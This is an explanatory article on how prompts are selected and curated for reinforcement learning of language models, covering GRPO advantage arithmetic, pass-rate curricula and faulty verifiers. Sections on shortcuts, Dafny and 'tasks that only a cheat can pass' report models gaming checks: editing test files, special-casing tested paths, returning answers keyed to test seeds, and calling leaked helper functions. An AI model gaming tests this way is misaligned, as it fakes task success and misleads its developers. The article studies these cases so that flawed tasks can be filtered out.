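# Prompt selection and curricula in reinforcement learning of language models

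## What serves as the environment when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to act in the ways that scored well. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. They give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Each task is given as a prompt, which includes the text that sets the task and any files or tools that come with it. Prompt selection means deciding which prompts the model practises on and how often. A curriculum is a rule that changes this decision during training, for example by moving from easy problems to harder ones.

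Older uses of reinforcement learning include robotics and games. A robot arm might, for example, have to stack blocks. At each moment the arm is in some state (the angles of its joints and the positions of the blocks) and takes an action (voltages to its motors), and a physics simulator computes the next state and the reward. If the arm knocks the stack over, it has to continue with blocks all over the table. Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward. The agent maximises its total reward over an episode, so a move that earns nothing now may be worth making if it leads to more reward later.

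The agent's behaviour also determines what it learns from. A maze-running agent that never leaves the first room collects no experience of the second, however long it trains.

### Prompts in place of a simulator

When a language model is trained on single answers, the environment consists only of prompts and a verifier that scores answers. The developer's prompts and the probability of drawing each one make up the prompt distribution D. Each episode begins with a prompt x drawn from D. The policy, which is the model in training treated as a probability distribution over answers, generates an answer y. The verifier, either a program or a second model acting as judge, then gives the answer a reward r(x, y), and the episode ends. Most of the evidence on prompt selection comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the verifier is an automatic check. It might compare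 the final number with the known solution of a maths problem, or run a program against tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The probability that the current policy gets prompt x right is the pass rate, p(x). Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write the basic objective of training in terms of it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

This is the average pass rate over D. Because it depends on D, a developer who changes the mix of prompts also changes the training objective. Suppose 90% of the prompts are arithmetic problems that the model gets right 95% of the time, and 10% are geometry problems that it gets right 10% of the time. The average is 86.5%. If the proportions are swapped, the same model averages 18.5%, and nearly all the reward it could still gain is from geometry.

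OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the early chat-style model InstructGPT, described its reinforcement learning set-up as a "bandit environment". The environment presented a random customer prompt, scored the response with a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer) and ended the episode. It consisted of only the reward model and about 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's API, with no more than 200 from any one user.

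The standard bandit problem is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one by playing. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets a clue before each choice, such as a display colour that changes between rounds and determines which machine is best. The gambler can learn which machine to play for each colour, but the choice of machine doesn't affect which colour comes next. In language model training, the prompt corresponds to the colour and the complete answer to the chosen machine. As long as D stays fixed, the model's answer to one maths problem doesn't affect which problem comes next.

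Sun and colleagues treat the whole reasoning trace as a single decision, because nothing outside the model intervenes while it writes and the reward arrives only at the end. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so every answer is in a sense a long series of actions, and the training software computes its updates at that level. But the "next state" after each token is just the text so far with that token added.

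In a simulator, the agent mostly picks its own situations through its actions, and a researcher who wants it to see the second room has to encourage exploration. When each episode is a single answer, the developer picks the situations, and can raise the share of geometry prompts from 10% to 90% by editing a sampling table. Giving some prompts more weight in the update has much the same effect. Game researchers were choosing their agents' levels years earlier, so Sun and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they argue that this control has no direct counterpart in standard reinforcement learning. But a level fixes only where an episode begins, and the agent's moves determine what it meets afterwards, whereas in a single-answer episode only the model's own text follows the prompt.

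### Tasks with tools

The bandit picture fits less well once the model can act. A model with access to a code repository and a command line may edit a file, run the tests, read an error message and edit again. Each edit changes the repository that the next command runs on. In a simulated company, the model can't take back an email it sent to the wrong colleague. These actions have consequences in the same sense as a robot arm's, and two rollouts (complete attempts sampled from the policy) that start from the same prompt may end in very different states.

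*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, formally distinguishes single-answer tasks from agent tasks. A single-answer task has one state, the prompt, and the episode lasts one step. An agent task has many steps, a state that changes, and rewards that may arrive along the way. The model usually sees only part of that state. In a text adventure used as an example in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model writes "go south" and the game returns a line about a garden, while the full map stays hidden. *Agent-R1* (2025) treats each turn of such an exchange as one step and lets the environment construct what the model sees next, instead of just appending to the text. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), older simulators, such as those used in robotics, had predefined states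 and actions, whereas environments for language models accept open-ended language and tool calls and may return anything from a web page to the output of a program.

In agent training, "environment" means the prompt, the sandbox (the repository, website or mock company where the model's actions take effect) and the verifier together. The research group Epoch AI similarly describes a task, a set of actions and a grader. A harness connects the parts. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results.

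So the developer selects a starting point for the whole package, and the text may be the least important part. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), by the maintainers of an open interface for such environments, gives the word game Wordle as a small example. The model has six tries to guess a five-letter word, and after each guess it learns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. The instructions can be the same in every episode, with only the hidden word changing.

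In other tasks, the wording of the prompt matters much more. The same article reports that agents in Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the company Turing, succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named calendars by explicit identifiers, and about 40% of the time when the same tasks used ordinary descriptions. These figures measure agents' performance, not the effect of training on either version, but they do mean that a pass rate applies only to a specific wording of a prompt in a specific sandbox. For training purposes, a reworded prompt is therefore a different task.

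Choosing prompts gives less control over the distribution of situations here than it does with single answers. The prompt still sets the first state of each episode, as the choice of level does in a game, but the model's own actions determine the states that follow.

### One training step, with numbers

Most RLVR systems use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a variant of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as an alternative to PPO, which needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. That prediction serves as a baseline: an answer counts as good if it beats expectations. GRPO takes its baseline from the policy's other answers to the same prompt, and so does without the second network. One step goes like this:

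1. Draw a batch of prompts from D.
2. For each prompt, sample several rollouts from the current policy. These are the prompt's group.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout.
4. Compute each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
5. Adjust the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move far in one update, and a penalty (the KL term) discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

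Suppose one of the group's eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65. Each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. Every token in the correct rollout receives the same +2.65, including those in false starts, because a single score at the end doesn't distinguish its good steps from its bad ones.

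| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A success therefore gets seven times the advantage when it is the only one among the eight rollouts as when seven of them succeed. When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A prompt that produces such a group is called a zero-variance prompt. Its rollouts still take computing time, but only the KL penalty remains in the loss, and it carries no information about how to solve the task.

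Zero variance is a fact about one sample, though, and a prompt may have it in one step and lose it in the next. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of N rollouts contains both successes and failures:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With a pass rate of 12.5% and eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is about 66%. Roughly a third of the time, the model fails all eight attempts at a prompt that it can sometimes solve. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of a mixed group is below 8%. Sampling 64 rollouts, as *DeepSeekMath* did for each question, would raise it to 47%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how the other answers in its group did. The alternative to more rollouts is to choose better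 prompts, and some systems do this by drawing more prompts until every group in the batch is mixed. Any such choice relies on an estimate of p(x), because nobody observes it directly, and eight rollouts can only estimate it as a multiple of one eighth.

The same arithmetic means that verifier faults can badly distort training. Sergio Paniego, one of the OpenEnv maintainers, was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code, and found that rendering timeouts and unavailable scorers returned a reward of zero, as though the painting were bad. With pass/fail rewards, a group of eight correct answers gives no training signal, but a false zero for one of them would give that answer an advantage of −2.65. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Paniego fixed the problem by returning no score for the failed attempts and leaving them out of the group.

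### Earlier work on curricula

Choosing what a learner practises on is a much older idea. Animal trainers call it shaping. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman argued, from experiments with a small neural network and a simple grammar, that successful learning depended on starting small, a conclusion that Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned six years later. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. Let P be the distribution of examples that the learner should eventually handle. A curriculum gives each example z a weight between 0 and 1, and at stage λ the learner trains on

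$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

At first the weights favour easy examples. From one stage to the next, no weight may decrease, and the diversity of the examples (measured as entropy) must increase. By the end every weight is 1, so the learner is training on P itself.

In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart after first practising on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when the easy shapes took up the first half of the available training time. A network trained on both sets from the start did worse, so the advantage did not come only from seeing more examples. In another experiment, a small language model began with Wikipedia passages containing only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary grew by 5,000 with each pass until it reached 20,000. The test measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far down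 the model's ranking the correct next word was. The result was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

These networks learned from text and labelled pictures, without rewards. The definition fits current practice only loosely, because a developer who drops the prompts that a model has mastered lowers their weights, and under the definition weights can't fall. Current practice is closer to a suggestion in the paper's closing discussion, that a learner should concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities, neither too easy nor too hard.

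A decade later, *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) applied a version of that suggestion to games that generate each level from a random seed, which allows any level to be replayed. Training usually drew levels uniformly. The paper's method instead scores each level by the average error in the agent's predictions of its own future reward, and replays high-scoring levels more often. The agent predicts accurately on levels far beyond its ability, where it expects to fail, and on levels it solves consistently. Its errors are large at the limit of its ability, where results keep changing. Because scores become outdated as the agent improves, the method also favours levels that it has not revisited recently. Agents did significantly better on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. GRPO has no network that predicts reward, so it cannot supply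 this score, and methods for language models commonly use the pass rate instead.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used software to build the levels. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as where the walls of a maze stand. Placing the walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and an adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails will build mazes with no route to the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the adversary with the second agent's score minus the first's. The adversary earns nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Similarly, an unsolvable prompt gives zero advantage in GRPO because every sampled response fails and gets the same reward. The adversary earns reward only by building mazes that are hard but solvable, and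 these get harder as the first agent improves.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) contrasts level replay, which curates levels the agent has already seen and adapts quickly, with PAIRED, which creates new levels and adapts slowly. Language-model developers now use both approaches, sometimes within one training run. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Zyphra whose reinforcement learning used four sets of prompts in order. The first covered maths and puzzles, and the second had 400 tasks whose difficulty adapted during training. The third covered maths and code, including synthetic environments that the developers built from competitive-programming material, and the fourth covered chat and instruction following.

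## Where do training prompts come from, and which must be thrown out?

A prompt for RLVR needs a task and a trustworthy way to score attempts, so developers look first in places where people have already written both. Maths competitions and textbooks supply problems with known answers, and programming contests supply problems with test cases. Public code repositories supply larger tasks. When someone reports a bug on GitHub and a programmer fixes it, the project's history keeps the report, the broken code, the fix and its tests. The model is given the report and the broken code, and its patch is scored by running the tests, which it doesn't see.

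SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 tasks of this kind in 20 programming languages. SWE-smith instead inserted bugs into working code and kept the tests that caught them, which produced 88,130 tasks. Both figures appear in *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by Prime Intellect, a training infrastructure provider that pooled 23 public collections behind one interface. The pool has over 365,000 tasks, including about 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web research and 28,600 at the command line. That total overstates how many are ready for training, because it includes benchmarks that developers normally reserve for testing and every SWE-rebench V2 task, though only 6,275 of those passed the company's own checks.

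Other kinds of work leave no public record that a developer can turn into tasks, so someone has to write the tasks. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that bounties and a residency scheme brought in more than 400 environments and evaluations in two months. The company's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that it also worked with NVIDIA to build 2,500 tasks based on office workflows to train the model Nemotron 3.5 Super. NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mentions olympiad-level programming and financial research in US company filings among the model's training environments.

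Individual training runs use far fewer prompts than the pools contain. Washbourne and colleagues trained ZAYA1-8B on 84,604 prompts in the first stage, about two thirds of them puzzles and the rest competition maths. The later maths and code stage used 18,656 prompts and then 12,092. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) drew on four public collections and kept about 5,000 prompts to train an agent that works with images.

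### Wrong reference answers

The most basic check is whether the reference answer is right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training items by hand from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions to translate into database queries. One author proposed corrections and the other verified them. They found errors in 372 items (62%).

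When a prompt's reference answer is wrong, correct rollouts go unrewarded and any rollout that makes the same mistake is rewarded. Zhu and Kang trained a maths model using an identical model's wrong answers as the reference answers. The model collected 149% more reward on this data, since it only had to repeat mistakes it already tended to make, but it ended up scoring about 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers.

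Shao and others had earlier reported a much smaller loss, under 5%, from training on entirely wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and sometimes the checking software failed to recognise a right answer in another format. They removed 16.4% of the data before running their own experiment.

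Researchers still dispute how much noise training tolerates, though their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured losses from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance mostly stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models tolerated 70% on maths and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. A loss of 1.5 points could be described as "close to clean" in one paper and "destructive" in the other. The BIRD result is harder to dismiss because people had really made those errors. Training on the original items instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

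The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Suppose a verifier rewards correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and that a share c of the policy's answers is truly correct. The average reward is

$$b + (a-b)\,c$$

As long as a is larger than b, a more accurate policy earns more reward, and random errors only reduce how much more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses theoretically whether noise only slows learning or changes where it ends, and finds that for random noise the answer depends on the same gap between a and b. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. If one recognisable kind of wrong answer always passes, the policy can earn full reward by producing only that kind.

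### Answers the model can guess

When a model can't solve a yes/no question, it can still guess the right answer half the time. By the formula for mixed groups, eight rollouts will then contain both successes and failures 99% of the time, so the pass rate makes the question look like an ideal training prompt. But the update reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. If the answer to most of the yes/no questions in the set is "yes", the model can learn to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Washbourne and colleagues list skewed answers like these among the shortcuts that can replace reasoning.

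For coding tasks, Prime Intellect runs the tests on the unmodified code and drops any task whose tests already pass, since a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. Other shortcuts appear only during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training logs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments each time. It checked for signs of shortcuts such as a large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that some constant answer earns that score. It also rebuilt the three best-scoring pieces of work in each environment to see what they did.

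### Specifications that don't match the request

In a repository task, the bug report is the request and the hidden tests determine what counts as meeting it. Collections usually admit a task if the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the original fix, which leaves open whether they would pass a different correct fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited this in SWE-Gym, a popular collection of 2,438 tasks. Two language models rated every condition in the relevant tests. For each suspect condition, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed from the original on the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. (When two of the authors examined 45 flagged conditions without seeing the verdicts, they both agreed on 33, so the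 true rate may be somewhat lower.)

In one task, the model must add a warning about an outdated feature. The report doesn't give the wording, but the test passes only if the warning matches the original sentence exactly. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. Training on such a group teaches the model to recall or guess the project's phrasing, which has little to do with fixing the problem.

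Discarding tasks the model never solves does little to reduce this flaw's effect on training, because those tasks have almost no effect on the policy anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' training sample, 74% of the never-solved tasks had the flaw, against 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. The filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied a fifth of the mixed groups.

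Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had matching difficulty:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (held-out tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

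These figures are averages of three runs. The results of individual audited and original runs overlap on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain over the two benchmarks than every original run.

A task description can also contain errors or give too much away. *Gym-Anything* (2026) turns ordinary software into training environments, and its audits found examples of both. One description named the wrong keys to press, which made the task impossible, and another explained how to use the interface step by step. A model trained on the second would practise following directions instead of working out what to do. Prime Intellect removes links to GitHub discussions from the SWE-rebench V2 task descriptions, and hides the test files that some collections leave readable in the sandbox.

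### The Dafny study

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves whether code meets a formal specification. Rewards based on these proofs can still be bad if the specification is flawed. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

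Some of that gain came from tasks the model could pass without solving the problem. One task's specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that returned zero passed. Another, about the area left on a farm, included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan examined the outputs for only five logged prompts, so the share of the gain that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

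Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 score a broader set of 2,334 tasks from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification matched the request, how much of the solution it leaked, and how hard the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, allowing some leakage. Only 29% of the tasks derived from APPS survived, compared with 58% of the rest, which suggests that the first run had used an unusually weak source.

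Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. Held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097 by the end. Reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan argues that filtering made the reward more trustworthy but scarcer, since fewer groups contained both successes and failures, and only 919 tasks were left to train on. The two runs used different test tasks and output formats, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was fake.

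A third run used a larger model and allowed it four attempts at each task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out tasks verified from 5.4% to 31.1%. But 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt, so the model had learned to write better first solutions and had learned very little about repairing failed ones.

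### Broken sandboxes, test overlap and duplicates

To find broken sandboxes, Prime Intellect applies the reference fix and runs the tests, retrying failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tasks from ones that never work. Together with the check on untouched code, this removed very different shares of the collections:

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
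| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The last figure is low partly because the company dropped whole programming languages whose sandboxes didn't work. A sandbox that fails at random does more harm than one that always fails, because it penalises correct work. Yan and colleagues found a related fault in recorded demonstrations, which models imitate before reinforcement learning starts. Some contained code that couldn't run, followed by a correct result. A model that imitates these learns to ignore error messages and make up the output, so the team ran all the code and discarded any demonstration whose code failed.

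Overlap between training prompts and test benchmarks mostly makes test scores less reliable. A model that has practised on a benchmark's questions can recall the answers, so its score no longer indicates how it would do on new ones. For text problems, developers commonly search for long runs of words shared with benchmark questions, which misses paraphrases. For code, they can keep whole projects separate, as Zhang and colleagues did by testing only on repositories absent from the training tasks. Developers can also use problems that are newer than the model. Zhu and Kang included competitions held after their base model's last update, and SWE-rebench V2 keeps collecting recent fixes. This protection is temporary, since the next model's training text may include those problems.

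Near-duplicates cause unintended changes in the prompt distribution. A problem that appears five times is trained on five times as often, and if one copy lands in the test set, it contaminates the test. WideSeek, a collection of web-research questions in Prime Intellect's pool, comes as three overlapping sets of 20,000 questions each. Only 44,632 of the questions are distinct, so joining the sets without removing duplicates would make about a quarter of the result repeats. Removing duplicates and unusable tasks cut SWE-Gym from 2,438 tasks to 2,265 before the audit began.

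### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Suppose a repository task can't be solved because a necessary file is missing. If the tests are secure, all eight rollouts fail and the only harm is wasted computing time. But if the model can edit the test file and does so in one rollout, the update strongly favours that rollout and makes the other seven less likely, including any that truthfully reported that the task was impossible. Only exploits can earn the reward on this task, whereas on a solvable task with editable tests, honest solutions earn it too, so cheating has no advantage over them.

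Filtering prompts by pass rate makes exploitable tasks more harmful. If one rollout in eight succeeds by cheating, the task looks hard but learnable, and as the exploit spreads, the model seems to be mastering the task. The prompt stops affecting training only when every rollout cheats. Some learned exploits also carry over to the model's other behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found a milder real case in SWE-Gym, where one task's test also checked a feature that the report never mentioned. Of 40 rollouts during training, 30 did what the report asked but received no reward. The only rewarded rollout did more than the report asked.

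Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often wrong patches pass the tests in data that developers have used. SWE-smith's developers had released the agent attempts on which they trained a coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 patches that differed from the reference fix with the fix itself by running both, then had a language model review the patches that behaved differently on a case described in the task. The model judged 60 patches, or 6.9%, to be wrong. The rate for R2E-Gym was 5.4%. One wrong patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. No person labelled these cases, and a second model's stricter judgements would put the SWE-smith rate nearer 10%.

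Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate. On the tasks they audited, 26% of the distinct passing patches from their base model were wrong. The two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of "wrong". Adding tests that caught a quarter of these patches didn't detectably change held-out scores, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so they couldn't have shown whether the model now produced fewer of them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) does report a gain from stronger tests, based on single runs.

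Repairing weak tests is difficult. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 62% of the new tests failed on the reference fix. People are more reliable but slow. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks.

### Curation as part of the algorithm

Washbourne and colleagues call difficulty curation a fundamental part of the reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than cleaning done once before training. Between major stages, they filtered their prompts again using the current policy. When learning stalled, they could typically trace it to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were impossible within the allowed length, or a flaw in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

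Their argument about verifier flaws depends on which prompts still produce mixed groups. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 50 have faulty verifiers. Early in training, half of each kind might give mixed groups, so 25 of the 500 useful prompts, or 5%, are faulty. Later, the model has mastered most of the sound prompts, and only 75 of them still give mixed groups. If the same 25 faulty prompts do too, they now make up a quarter of the prompts the model learns from, even though the dataset is the same.

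The SWE-Gym experiment fits this argument, although Washbourne and colleagues did not test it by comparing runs with and without the repeated filtering. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, models trained on the original and audited data scored similarly for the first 40 steps. By step 80, the original-data models had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while the audited-data models scored 53.0%.

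## Why does a prompt teach most when the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails?

A GRPO update compares a prompt's successful rollouts with its failed ones, so the group has to contain both. The variance of the rewards measures how evenly they split. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared reward is the same as the average reward, p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

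$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero for a prompt that the model always solves or never solves. It reaches its maximum, 0.25, when the model solves the prompt half the time. The chance that a group of N rollouts is mixed, $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$, also peaks there, but it is much flatter in the middle:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Mixed groups, N = 8 | Mixed groups, N = 16 | Mixed groups, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
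| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Real collections contain many prompts near the bottom of this table. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. Llama failed 4.0% of the problems on all 64 attempts and solved 7.2% on all 64, and Bay and Yearick treat these as prompts that would give no signal at any group size. This is slightly too strong, because a model with a true pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

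### The size of one update

The table of advantages in the first section seems to favour hard prompts. A success gets +2.65 when it is the only one among eight rollouts, and only +1.00 when four succeed. But in the first case there is just one such rollout to push on. Bay and Yearick show that the whole group's update, with k successes out of N and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

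Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction, in the space of the model's weights, that makes the successful rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failures. Their difference contrasts right answers with wrong ones. The multiplier in front is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO also divides by when it computes advantages. It is 0.33 for one success in eight (one rollout times 2.65, divided by eight) and 0.5 for four successes.

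Averaged over all the groups a prompt might produce, including the unmixed ones, the multiplier for eight rollouts is 0.46 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 10% and 0.026 at 1%. If the contrast has the same length for every prompt, a prompt that the model solves half the time moves the weights about 18 times as far as one it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups narrow the gap but take more compute, and even unlimited rollouts would leave a factor of five. Bay and Yearick calculate that a 50% prompt needs 11 rollouts to get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a 5% prompt needs 69.

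### Signal and noise

A large update isn't necessarily a good one, since a small group gives only a rough estimate of the right direction. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, measured the quality of this estimate by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance from one group to another. They proved that for pass rates below 25% or above 75%, and at least three rollouts,

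$$\text{SNR} < 4N\,p(1-p)$$

So the ratio falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. With eight rollouts, it can't exceed 2.9 at a pass rate of 10%, or 0.32 at 1%. They also showed that the expected gain from one step of a standard size is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right)$$

where ∇p is the gradient of the pass rate. This guarantees progress only when the SNR is above 1, and with eight rollouts the ceiling drops below 1 at a pass rate of about 3%. A smaller step could still make some progress on such a prompt, only slowly.

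In September 2025, Zhang, Mei and colleagues added a note to their preprint saying that they were investigating an issue, but they did not describe it. The proof of this theorem is still correct. It needs only the law of total variance and the moments of the binomial distribution.

The theorem sets only a ceiling, and only for pass rates near the extremes, so it doesn't show that 50% is the best pass rate. *CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives a ceiling that covers the whole range. If one update changes the policy by at most a small KL divergence $\delta$, the improvement on a prompt with pass rate $p$ is at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,p(1-p)}$. This ceiling is highest at 50%, but how close a real update comes to it depends on the prompt.

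### Why GRPO seems to favour the extremes

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, asked what GRPO really maximises. The plain objective is the average pass rate. They showed that when groups are very large, dividing by the standard deviation turns it into the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Sun and colleagues write such changes as a weight w on each prompt:

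$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,w(x)\,\nabla p(x)\,], \qquad w_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 for a prompt with a pass rate of 50% and about 10 for one at 1% or 99%, so GRPO gives its largest weights to the prompts that, by the previous calculations, barely change the model.

Both statements are true, because the weight multiplies ∇p, which is itself tiny near the extremes. The simplest example is a model with a single parameter θ and a pass rate given by the logistic curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of this curve is p(1−p). Raising θ by 0.1 lifts the pass rate from 50% to about 52.5%, but from 1% to only about 1.1%. Multiplying the slope by GRPO's weight gives

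$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \times p(1-p) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.1 at 1%. GRPO's weight makes up for part of the shrinkage, and the peak stays in the middle.

The factor p(1−p) also appears in full-sized models. For any policy, ∇p equals p(1−p) times the contrast between right and wrong answers, which is the average gradient of log-probability over right answers minus the average over wrong ones. This contrast is always 1 in the logistic model. In a language model its length can vary between prompts, and if it tends to be longer for hard prompts, the most useful pass rate is below 50%.

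In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested this on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Without changing the data, they made the size of the update proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This peaks at a pass rate of 1/(1+α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 33% for α = 2. In theory, α = 1 is best if every prompt carries the same signal, because it gives the noisiest gradients the least weight. Updates focused on pass rates between 30% and 50% did best, whether the test allowed one attempt or 100. The best setting was α = 2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and α = 1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems. But the smaller model also started with an average pass rate of about 30%, compared with about 50% for the larger one, so size may not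 be the reason.

### The effective prompt distribution

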